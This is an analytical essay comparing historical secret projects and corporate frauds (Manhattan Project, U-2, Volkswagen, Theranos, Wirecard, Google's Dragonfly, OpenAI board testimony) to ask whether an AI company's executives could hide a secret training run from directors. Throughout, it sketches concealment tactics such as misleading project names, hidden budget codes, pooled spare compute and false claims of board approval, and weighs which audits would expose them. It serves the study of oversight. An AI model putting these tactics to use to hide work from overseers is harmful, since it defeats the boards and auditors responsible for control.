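History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports Wellerstein's view that it was something of an open secret in wartime Washington that the Army was working on a new weapon involving atomic energy. People there could combine rumours from several sources, which the residents of Santa Fe couldn't do. Wellerstein disagrees with the director of the Office of Censorship, who called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war".

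Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had less information than either group but still worked out that a bomb project existed. American physicists had begun holding back their own results in 1939, and the Nuclear Museum dates Bush's ban on further uranium publications to 1940. Flyorov had helped to discover a new form of nuclear fission in 1940 and expected foreign colleagues to respond. When he looked through American and British journals early in 1942, he found nothing on the subject, and the leading physicists had stopped publishing altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. He could infer this from the missing papers because he knew what those physicists would otherwise have been writing about.

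Soviet intelligence had better evidence because some of the scientists supplied it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and he wasn't the only spy there. The project's security staff missed the spying. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the internal history, written in 1944, whose writers believed they had prevented any substantial leak of information. Soviet agents therefore knew a good deal about the bomb while Truman was vice president and had no official knowledge of it.

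Many people at an AI company have the expertise to recognize a secret project, as Flyorov did, whereas few of those who noticed the Manhattan Project had comparable knowledge. A hidden run would have far fewer witnesses, but a larger share of them could guess what it was. They still might not know whether the board had approved it, a question Flyorov didn't have to consider.

The Soviet case also weakens the argument that foreign spies would expose a secret AI project. Soviet intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project but kept quiet, because revealing what it knew would have endangered its agents and its own bomb programme. A rival government that discovered a hidden model would have similar reasons not to tell the company's directors.

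### Making secret spending permanent

After the war, Congress turned some of Groves's improvised arrangements into law. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 allowed other departments to transfer money to the CIA, so most of the agency's budget could be hidden under misleading headings in theirs. The defence department also has secret projects, called special access programmes, which only people on an approved list may know about. Journalists call all this spending the black budget.

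Unlike in 1944, the law now sets out who must be told. The secretary of defence has to report special access programmes to the defence committees of Congress. He may withhold the details of the most sensitive ones from the full committees, but must still give them to the chairman and the senior minority-party member of each. This is roughly what Stimson did with Rayburn and his colleagues, except that Stimson could choose whom to tell.

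**The U-2.** In 1949 Congress also allowed the director of the CIA to spend money on confidential purposes with only his signed certificate in place of the usual receipts. The agency used this power to buy the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet air defences. In February 1955, while lawyers were still negotiating the contract, the CIA kept work going by mailing about $1.26 million to the home of Kelly Johnson, the engineer who ran the project at Lockheed. The following month's contract set a price of $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, and Lockheed delivered them for less.

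The money for the U-2 left few traces outside the CIA, but the aeroplane's unusual parts and fuel left some. Ordinary altimeters went up to 45,000 feet and the U-2 needed one that went to 80,000, so the CIA falsely told the manufacturer it was for experimental rocket planes. Shell made the fuel from ingredients it normally used for Flit, a fly spray, which caused a nationwide shortage of Flit in 1955. Shoppers could not have guessed the cause from the shortage alone.

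Four members of Congress learned about the U-2 in 1956. Two of them, Clarence Cannon and John Taber, had been on the Oak Ridge tour with Engel. Taber was also one of the two colleagues who had urged Patterson to give Engel his cost breakdown.

The CIA kept records even of money it could spend without receipts. Its 1959 instruction, *Decentralized Allotment Control Procedure*, says that for years the offices handling confidential funds had kept their own control records and sent monthly summaries to the agency's finance division. The director's certificate kept outsiders from checking the spending. A company's chief executive has no such certificate, but could get a similar effect by creating a budget code for a confidential project and telling the finance staff not to ask what it covers. The staff would still record the totals, and a later investigator could start from those.

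**The Glomar Explorer.** In 1968 a Soviet submarine sank in the Pacific, and the CIA decided to raise it. That required an enormous ship with a hole in the bottom, a tall derrick and miles of steel pipe, which nobody could build unnoticed. So the agency disguised it as a mining ship, and the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that he would mine the ocean floor for lumps of manganese. Few people doubted this, since a real mining ship would have looked much the same and Hughes was known for expensive, eccentric ventures. In the summer of 1974 the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* recovered part of the submarine.

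The cover story failed because of a burglary unrelated to the ship. In June 1974, burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and Hughes's staff later found that a memo about the project was missing. The CIA alerted the FBI, which had to tell the local police what to look for, and the story spread from there to reporters. The *Los Angeles Times* published a version in February 1975. William Colby, the director of the CIA, persuaded other news organisations to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it in March.

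A company's version of the ocean mining cover story would be to call the hidden run a scaling experiment, which no observation of the chips could contradict. The Glomar case suggests that a stray document would be a greater risk to the secret than anyone watching the chips. The five people in the invented scene might write very little down, but they would need some way to tell one another which job was which.

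The National Reconnaissance Office buys and runs American spy satellites, and the government didn't admit that the agency existed until 1992. In August 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee complained publicly that the agency was building a headquarters near Dulles airport, outside Washington, for more than $300 million and had not told the committee the full price. The complex was in plain view of the road, but local officials thought it belonged to Rockwell, a defence contractor. Congress had been paying for it in pieces scattered through the agency's general budget. A joint review by the defence department and the CIA found no intention to mislead Congress but criticised how the agency had presented the costs.

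A year later the press reported that the agency had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent money, and by the spring of 1996 estimates had reached nearly $4 billion. Congress had approved the money for satellites that took longer to build or lasted longer in orbit than planned, so the agency didn't need it on schedule. Several offices within the agency kept their own reserves, and nobody had a reliable total. In February 1996 the director of the CIA and the secretary of defence dismissed the agency's two top officials.

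Each office could justify its own reserve, so this money could accumulate without anyone falsifying an entry, and the problem appeared only when somebody added the reserves up. Spare computing could build up the same way if several teams at an AI company each reserve more chips than they need. A chief executive who knew about the surplus could use it for a secret run without taking chips that any team was using. A board that sees only the company's total compute bill would be like the senators, who approved the agency's budget every year without knowing how much was left over.

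In 1988 the Navy ordered the A-12 stealth bomber (unrelated to the earlier CIA spy plane of the same name) from General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. It was a special access programme, so few people outside it could examine its costs. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, told Congress that it was going well. Five weeks later the contractors admitted that they would miss the first-flight date and exceed the price limit by more than they could afford. A Navy lawyer investigated and found that the programme's managers had known of higher cost estimates but relied on more optimistic ones. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, after the government had paid more than $2 billion. The resulting lawsuit lasted until 2014.

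Secrecy wasn't the only cause, because unclassified weapons also run over budget and managers like to report good news. But classification reduced the number of independent analysts who could have challenged the managers' figures, and the person misled was the head of the department that had classified the programme. The A-12 gives directors a reason to be wary of compartments even when they trust the chief executive, who may know no more about a closed project than its managers choose to report. A few employees could also misuse a compartment that the chief executive had approved for honest reasons.

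### How far a company resembles a government

The law helped keep all of these projects secret. A Manhattan Project worker who talked risked prosecution under the Espionage Act, the government could ask newspapers to keep quiet, and officials could refuse to let a senator into a factory. A chief executive can use confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal to stop staff from talking, but neither stops a journalist who already has the story, and California now limits what such agreements can forbid. The chief executive also cannot lawfully refuse information to a director who insists on it.

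The wartime workers also had a better reason to cooperate than an AI company's staff would. The project's own history, quoted by Aftergood, lists patriotism and loyalty to the fighting men as the main reasons for keeping the secret, and its security staff usually just reprimanded people who talked carelessly. Pry doubts that a modern government could rely on so much trust between politicians, even in an equally dangerous situation. Four engineers might keep quiet for money, out of loyalty to the chief executive, or because they believe the secret protects the company from spies. Only the third reason resembles the wartime one, and it would hold only as long as the engineers believed that the board knew.

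Groves had an advantage that the chief executive would lack, because a few people entitled to oversee the money had agreed to the secrecy. Their agreement helped when somebody asked questions. Truman stopped inquiring because Stimson, a cabinet member known for his integrity, asked him to, and Patterson could remind Engel that Stimson had already discussed the project with the speaker. If a company's finance chief grew suspicious, the chief executive would have no director to send her to. He could lie and claim that the chair had approved the project, but one call to the chair would expose him. If he did tell the chair or the audit committee, the project would be a compartment that the board had accepted, as the Manhattan Project was for the leaders of Congress.

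But he would have much less to hide. The Manhattan Project took three years and a workforce 24,000 times the size of the group in the invented scene. It needed new towns, new factories and thousands of tons of a precious metal. The small run would take 100 days in an existing building, on chips the company has already paid for. Groves did not need help from Congress while he could use money the War Department already had, and he had to tell the seven leaders only when he needed more. The small run would never need more money, but the large run might if the company had to buy capacity to replace the chips it took.

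The Manhattan Project's security staff also reported to its director. According to a history of American counterintelligence on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, the project's rapid growth weakened security, and the Army responded by giving the project more direct control of the security system. Groves's investigators were responsible for finding foreign agents and workers who talked, not for checking whether Groves was telling Congress enough. An AI company's security staff normally report to its executives too. Tighter security against spies, which many people want these companies to adopt, could therefore also make it easier for a chief executive to find out which employee has been asking about 3,300 missing chips.

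## Facts hidden inside companies: Volkswagen, Theranos and Wirecard

Volkswagen, the blood-testing company Theranos and the German payments company Wirecard hid awkward facts for years, even though companies, unlike wartime governments, can't censor the press or prosecute employees for revealing secrets. Investigators later worked out who had known and which records would have exposed the facts.

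### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, would take full effect in 2007. The managers in charge realised they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. Volkswagen admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, that its engineers cheated instead.

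American regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared the car's movements with that sequence. When the two matched, the software ran the pollution controls fully and the car passed. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of pollution. From 2009 to 2015 the company sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States, including some with larger engines from its subsidiary Audi.

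The idea came from Audi. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the "acoustic function" in Audi's software was purely a way to beat the test, and that they absolutely could not use it in that form in American cars. Anyone who saw only the name would probably have thought the function made the engine quieter. The name didn't hide the function's purpose from the people who worked on the software, but it gave others no reason to ask about it. The false project name in the invented scene has the same purpose.

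The engineers argued about the software repeatedly, but each time a manager who wanted to sell the cars overruled the objections. In the autumn of 2006 junior engineers, with their own managers' support, took their objections to the head of engine development. At a meeting that November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. His successor overruled the doubters after another heated meeting in October 2007. Some employees objected again when engineers wanted to improve the software, and in April 2013 an even more senior manager approved the improvement.

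An outside supplier also knew. IAV, a Berlin engineering company, helped to design and test the software and later agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Volkswagen*. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. Cloud providers that own shares in an AI company have a similar financial reason to keep quiet.

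The secret nearly came out in 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They explained this separately to two senior managers, using a document that showed how the software worked, and each manager told them to destroy the document. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers isn't steered. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

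It is less clear how far up the company the knowledge went. Volkswagen has a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that oversees it. Half of the supervisory board represents employees, so a worried engineer had a route to the directors that few American companies offer. The six "supervisors" in the plea agreement all ranked below the management board, and the agreement doesn't cover what the supervisory board knew. Olaf Lies, a regional minister who sat on the supervisory board, told the BBC in September 2015 that its members had learned of the problem only at their last meeting, shortly before the media did. American prosecutors later charged Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive until September 2015 and has denied wrongdoing.

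The admissions draw heavily on an investigation by a law firm that Volkswagen hired, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. They are good evidence of what the company conceded, but weaker evidence that nobody more senior was involved.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the software by measuring the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two of the cars had Volkswagen's engine and emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The company could prepare for the official test because regulators published it, but its software could not detect that a researcher was measuring exhaust on the road.

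Volkswagen took eighteen months to admit the cheating. The California Air Resources Board, which approves cars for sale in the state, ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. A Volkswagen task force replied with false technical explanations and offers of repairs, and privately warned a senior manager how large the fines could be. Regulators then threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 managers approved a script for continuing to hide the software, but at a meeting the next day an employee ignored it and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers.

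Even then, asking questions without running tests didn't uncover the cheating. In January 2015 the California regulator asked Audi to confirm that its larger engines didn't have the same problem. Audi employees gave a presentation on 24 March saying they didn't, and the regulator approved the cars the next day. In November the federal Environmental Protection Agency announced that Audi had cheated with those engines too.

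Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating to regulators on 3 September 2015. Around that time, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. An in-house lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve records was coming and that they should check their files, which several understood as advice to delete them. At least two employees asked people at the Berlin supplier to delete files too, and one manager had a hard drive thrown away. Volkswagen later recovered many of the documents. Deleting files that late takes many people, and each of them becomes a witness. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion for customers and environmental repairs.

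### Theranos's borrowed machines

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in California in 2003. She and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, told investors that Theranos had built a small machine that could run any standard blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) upheld their fraud convictions for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Holmes*. She wrote that Theranos had developed 300 tests for small samples, but only 12 ever ran on its own machine, the Edison. Staff ran the rest on other manufacturers' analysers, some of which they had modified.

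Holmes and Balwani hid this from visitors with a staged demonstration. They put important guests, including investors, in a room with a Theranos machine that appeared to be testing their blood. But the machine was running a program that did nothing, and staff tested some of the samples elsewhere on other companies' equipment. The guests saw a real machine and received real results, and had no way of knowing that the two were unconnected. Similarly, a director who watches a demonstration of an approved AI model would learn nothing about what else the company's chips were doing.

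Many outsiders each knew a fact that contradicted part of Theranos's story. Holmes told investors that drug companies had validated the technology, and gave them reports to which she had added those companies' logos. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable". Walgreens, which offered the tests in its pharmacies from the autumn of 2013, thought that Pfizer had written or approved the report with its logo, and asking Pfizer could have exposed the forgery. Walgreens knew that staff were drawing a lot of blood from patients' arms in the ordinary way, and it was reducing the planned number of shops while Holmes told investors that the partnership was growing.

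The military claims were just as easy to check. Holmes and Balwani led investors to believe that the armed forces were using the machine in the field. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the board in 2013, testified that they had never done so. An investor could have learned this by asking him.

Finance staff at Theranos knew that the company was earning almost nothing. Its controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that they had $15 million left and were spending up to $2 million a week. Yet one investor testified that the two had told him of $200 million in revenue from the defence department, and another had documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. Theranos reported total income of less than $2 million to the tax authorities for that year. As a private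 company, it didn't have to publish audited accounts, so investors relied on what Holmes and Balwani showed them. An audit would have been useful here because the lie concerned revenue, but it would be much less useful against a hidden training run whose cost the company had recorded correctly.

Laboratory staff saw the technical problem every day. Employees testified that the Edison kept failing quality control, a routine check using samples with known results. They told Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed their concerns or blamed something other than the machine. Former employees also said that Holmes discouraged teams from talking to one another, so few people could judge the whole product. But it didn't take much expertise to notice the failures. CBS News reports that the appeals court allowed the testimony of Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, because a layperson could have concluded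 from what she saw that the machine was unreliable.

Tyler Shultz, another young employee, was the grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state and a Theranos director. Tyler wrote to Holmes in the spring of 2014 about inaccurate results and poor quality control, got a scornful reply from Balwani, and resigned. He also told his grandfather, who believed Holmes. The other directors included Henry Kissinger and several former senators, generals and cabinet members. A few had medical backgrounds, but the board had far more experience of diplomacy and defence than of blood testing. Holmes also controlled almost all the votes, so the directors couldn't have outvoted her.

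The Theranos case is a reason to doubt that an anonymous channel to the board would expose a hidden training run. A director received a credible warning from his grandson that hadn't passed through Holmes, the chief executive, but he had no independent evidence to help him decide which of them to believe. The directors could have hired a laboratory to test the same blood samples on the Edison and a standard machine, at very little cost compared with the sums investors were putting in.

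Cheung and Shultz talked to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article about the company's problems on 15 October 2015. Cheung had also written to the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced late that year, found serious failures in tests on the Edison and the modified machines, and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided every patient result from the Edison.

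In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani. In May 2026 Balwani asked the Supreme Court to hear his case (Balwani, 2026).

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites, and belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It said that where it lacked a licence, partner companies processed the payments and owed it a share of the fees. In 2016, three such partners produced just over half of Wirecard's revenue and 95% of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to documents the Financial Times published in 2019.

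Most of this money never reached Wirecard's bank accounts. Wirecard said a trustee in Asia was holding it as security, in case the partners lost money on the payments they processed. The auditors at EY, who had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, could therefore see a balance on paper without seeing the cash arrive.

Some employees didn't accept this. In July 2017, someone in the Munich accounting team made a spreadsheet of the partners' contributions, which reached the newspaper. A whistleblower told its reporters that the revenue of a Dubai subsidiary never passed through the accounts where it should have appeared. The German financial regulator sided with the company. In February 2019 it temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and it also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

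In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows why years of audits hadn't settled the matter. Once a quarter, the trustee sent Wirecard a letter giving the balance it held for each subsidiary. Wirecard's accountants entered that balance in the books as a single sum, without any record of individual payments. KPMG found no discrepancies between the books and the letters, because the accountants had copied the balances from the letters.

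KPMG wanted independent evidence. Using bank statements, it traced €85 million of payments from the partners into real accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion more, it had only the trustee's letters. It asked for statements or confirmations from the bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money, but never got them. Wirecard said the trustee had ended the relationship late in 2019 and no longer answered. A second trustee took over that winter, though the management board's resolution appointing it was dated 20 February 2020. The money had supposedly moved to two other banks, whose statements named only the trustee, not Wirecard.

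The company also obstructed the investigation by postponing interviews, delivering some documents months late, and saying that nobody took minutes at management board meetings. It supplied a batch of contracts on 22 April 2020, five days before KPMG finished, which was too late to check whether they were genuine. At least some of the evidence was false. amediadragon's *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022), a blog post that reproduces a press report, describes forged papers, sent to both KPMG and EY, about a €50 million payment. The former head of accounting denied any part in the wider fraud and blamed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's second-in-command, who had fled. The chief executive, Markus Braun, also denied wrongdoing.

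Not all of KPMG's tests pointed to fraud. For December 2019 Wirecard handed over more than 200 million transaction records, and the totals differed from the partners' statements by no more than 0.017%. KPMG warned that it hadn't finished and still planned to ask individual merchants whether the transactions were real. An employee at one bank branch had also told KPMG in person that the trustee's account held money for Wirecard. KPMG still wanted written confirmation from the department at each bank that handled such inquiries, but the pandemic delayed the replies.

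An AI company's records could also all show the same false project name, so an auditor needs at least one record that didn't come from the people hiding the run.

KPMG could not establish whether Wirecard's partner revenues existed, but Wirecard presented the findings as good news. On 28 April, in a notice to investors titled *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), it claimed that its partner revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. Investors could check these claims against KPMG's report because Wirecard published it, whereas an AI company's directors might receive only the chief executive's summary of such a report.

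Wirecard still needed EY to approve its accounts for 2019, and this time EY wanted proof from the banks. According to BTW Media, Wirecard reported on 18 June 2020 that EY couldn't find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts and that some confirmations appeared to be false. Four days later the board said the money probably didn't exist. The two Philippine banks said Wirecard wasn't their customer, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June. A Munich court later declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they greatly overstated the company's assets.

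### What broke each secret

| | Volkswagen | Theranos | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Software cheated emissions tests | Other companies' machines ran most tests | €1.9 billion probably didn't exist |
| Who knew | Engineers, managers and a supplier | Holmes, Balwani and laboratory staff | Some executives; other staff had suspicions |
| Revealing records | Engine software, emails, presentations | Quality-control results and accounts | Spreadsheets of partner revenue; absence of bank statements |
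| Who could have checked | Regulators, by testing cars on the road | Directors, by comparing results with another laboratory's | Auditors, by asking the banks |
| How long it lasted | 2006 to 2015 | About 2010 to 2015 | From 2017 or earlier to 2020 |
| What ended it | Road tests and a threat to refuse approval | Former employees, a reporter and inspectors | Auditors who insisted on proof from the banks |

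The frauds at Volkswagen, Theranos and Wirecard all lasted longer than the typical executive's fraud, which takes 23 months to come to light, and far longer than the 100 days a small hidden run would take. They lasted even though the secrets were not well kept inside the companies. At Volkswagen and Theranos, people raised objections with their managers early and repeatedly, and at Wirecard staff took documents to a newspaper more than a year before the collapse.

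The people responsible for checking these companies had mostly relied on evidence the companies could prepare. Volkswagen knew the speeds used in the official test, Theranos chose what visitors saw, and Wirecard presented a trustee's letters in place of bank statements. Volkswagen's secret began to come out when researchers measured the exhaust themselves, and Wirecard's when auditors insisted on hearing from the banks. Theranos fits this pattern less well, because its laboratory's own quality-control results already showed the problem. Inspectors found it because a former employee had told them where to look and the company didn't know when they were coming.

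Measurement alone didn't make Volkswagen or Wirecard give in. Volkswagen disputed the road tests for nearly a year and a half, and Wirecard lasted almost two months after KPMG's report. Each gave in when someone could withhold something it needed, which was approval to sell cars for Volkswagen and a signature on the accounts for Wirecard. An AI company's audit committee would have this kind of power over a chief executive if it could refuse to approve the next computing budget until a cloud provider had sent it the chip-hour records directly.

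A hidden training run would be harder to check than any of these claims. Volkswagen, Theranos and Wirecard all told outsiders something false about a product or a sum of money, so outsiders had a claim to check. Someone who trains a secret model need not tell the public anything. The false statement would be a misleading project name used inside the company, and only a few people would know enough to doubt it.

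The three companies were also hiding failures, which kept producing new evidence. When Volkswagen's cars broke down, its engineers had to tell more managers about the software. Theranos ran short of money and had to make false claims to more investors, while patients received wrong results. One woman tested positive for HIV and then negative on two later tests. Wirecard had to report more fictitious cash as its reported revenue grew. By contrast, a successful training run ends after a few months with a working model. The person who wanted it could then stop deceiving anyone about the chips, although using the model might create new witnesses.

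### The companies that escaped

We can study these three cases only because the secrets came out, which distorts the lessons we draw from them. Suppose companies hide some facts that an outsider can easily measure, such as what comes out of an exhaust pipe, and others that appear only in records the company controls. If almost all exposed secrets are of the first kind, discovery will usually seem to come from an independent test, even if most secrets are of the second kind and nobody ever finds them. A training run on a company's own chips would be close to the second kind.

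Volkswagen's fraud might never have been discovered if the researchers had chosen other cars, or if the company had quietly fixed its engines before 2014. We don't know how many manufacturers did something similar and stopped before they were caught. The estimate based on Arthur Andersen's former clients, that at least two-thirds of corporate frauds normally stay hidden, gives some idea of the possible scale, but it covers frauds in general and not engineering secrets.

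Exposure also determines how much we know about each case. Volkswagen handed over evidence to reduce its punishment, prosecutors questioned Theranos's staff under oath, and Wirecard's insolvency put outsiders in charge of its files. Even so, it remains uncertain how much Volkswagen's top managers knew. If an AI company hid a model and then prospered, nobody would search its files.

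## Projects kept from staff and directors at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI have both kept important projects from people inside the company, including some whose job was to review or oversee the work. Nobody has shown that either company trained a model in secret. But these cases are more like a hidden training run than cases involving diesel engines or blood tests are, because engineers were building software at a large technology company and the evidence was on the company's own computers.

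### Google's censored search engine

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew in protest at the government's demands. In 2016 a few executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began discussing a new one. Engineers started building it early in 2017 under the code name Dragonfly. The phone app would hide results about subjects such as human rights and link each person's searches to a phone number.

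The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that executives told only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees about a China project, and warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with anyone else. Two sources said leaders often avoided writing about it and took no notes at high-level meetings. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, kept the teams apart, so they had to go through his staff even to discuss technical problems. One employee said the leaders' biggest fear was opposition inside the company.

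Dragonfly stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. That is over five times as long as the small run would take, and dozens of times as many people knew about Dragonfly as would know about the run. Most of the details come from four people who worked on the project, only one of whom gave his name, and Google declined to answer questions about those details. But Pichai publicly defended the project in October 2018, so its existence isn't in dispute.

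Google's rules required legal, privacy and security staff to review every new product before launch. In January 2017 Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years, got the job of reviewing Dragonfly's effects on privacy. When Beaumont heard at a meeting what the reviewers planned to check, Zunger recalled, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The six to eight reviewers wrote a report anyway, warning that Google would become part of the Chinese state's surveillance system.

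Zunger expected to discuss the report with Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly rescheduled. When it took place in June 2017, nobody told him or the security staff, and he believed this was deliberate. Caesar Sengupta, another Google executive, denied on Twitter that anyone had sidelined the reviewers. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, notes that Sengupta didn't mention his own leading role in the project.

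Engineers also collected searches that people in China typed into 265.com, a web directory that Google owned, and used them to work out which sites the app should block. Privacy staff should have reviewed this, but they learned of it from the press. They confronted the executives, and the engineers lost access to the data. According to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), two sources said that this effectively stopped the work. The privacy team could block something the project needed, but a hidden training run might not need anything from such a team, since it could use data the company had already approved for other models.

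Google co-founder Sergey Brin, a director of its parent company, told employees he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press revealed it. But three sources said Beaumont had assured the team that Brin had met Chinese officials and told them he wanted to return to the market. The team was also under instructions not to discuss the matter with Brin, Pichai or other top leaders. Two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them. Beaumont didn't respond to requests for comment.

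If their suspicion was right, the same trick could work at an AI company. A chief executive could falsely claim the chair's approval and tell staff that the project was too sensitive to discuss with directors. Engineers who already work under strict confidentiality rules might not find that strange.

### What colleagues found in Google's records

When the story broke, managers cut off employees' access to documents about Dragonfly and then restored it one document at a time, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). An engineer who had been asked to work on the project wrote a memo, which somebody posted to an internal mailing list for ethical concerns on 5 September. The engineer had found at least 215 people who seemed to be working on Dragonfly full-time, and code that dated back to May 2017. Three weeks before the memo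 was posted, Pichai had told employees that the plan was in its early stages.

The Intercept (2018) reported that Google's human resources staff emailed employees and ordered them to delete the memo. The emails contained hidden trackers that showed when somebody had read them. The engineer also wrote that the developers had hidden their code soon after the project leaked.

In December 2018 Sengupta told the Dragonfly team that Google had no current plans to launch the app and would move them to other cost centres, the budget headings it charges staff to. Some employees outside the project didn't trust this and began watching the code. The Intercept (2019) reported that they counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February, and found that about 100 people were still assigned to Dragonfly's cost centre.

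These figures are hard to interpret because one source said the number of changes had varied between about 150 and 500 a month since August 2017. December was therefore at the top of the usual range, but January and February averaged only a little over 200, which fits some Google sources' explanation that engineers were finishing old work. According to Futurism's *Censorship Lives*, Google responded to the employees' findings by calling the speculation "wholly inaccurate" and saying that nobody was working on Dragonfly. In July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*).

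Employees with no special powers found the project's approximate size, starting date, budget heading and level of activity, which is most of what an auditor would want to know. But The Intercept describes them searching these records only after its first story gave them a name to search for, when the code had existed for more than a year. Even after finding the activity, they couldn't tell whether the engineers were building something or clearing up.

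The reaction explains why executives had told so few people. *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018) puts the number of protesters at up to 1,400, several times as many as had known the secret. Executives who wanted to hide a model would have the same reason to keep the group small. Dragonfly, however, could never have stayed secret for good, because it needed permission from Beijing and a launch, neither of which a model for private use needs. One source said that Beaumont hoped most people would learn of Dragonfly on launch day.

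### What OpenAI's directors knew

Dragonfly's managers hid it mainly from other employees. At OpenAI, former directors complain that they sometimes knew less than the staff did.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that he had withheld information from the board for years. She blamed a pattern of dishonesty for the dismissal and disputed rumours that a secret technical advance had frightened the directors.

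Toner repeated much of this under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In her best-known example, she testified that the directors learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The Croatian news site tportal adds that an OpenAI employee had asked another director whether the board knew about the new product, and that Toner then saw screenshots of it on Twitter. She said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

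Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the whole board was unhappy about it. She is a less independent witness because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But Toner had described the launch in much the same way two years before the trial.

The directors did not know about a decision to release a product, which is less serious than not knowing about a training run. ChatGPT was a new way of using a type of model that OpenAI already sold to software developers. But the launch shows that news could reach the public before it reached the board, even though at least one employee had tried to find out what the directors knew.

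### Models that skipped a safety review

OpenAI also had a Deployment Safety Board, an internal group separate from the board of directors that reviewed new models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before this group had reviewed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). AIChief reports that she did not think the model itself posed a significant risk, but wanted people to follow the process reliably before models became more dangerous.

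Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Mint reported that former directors also testified that Altman had wrongly told them a new model had cleared its safety review.

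Murati could check the claim because Altman had attributed it to someone she could ask. Few engineers know a director they could ask about a confidential run.

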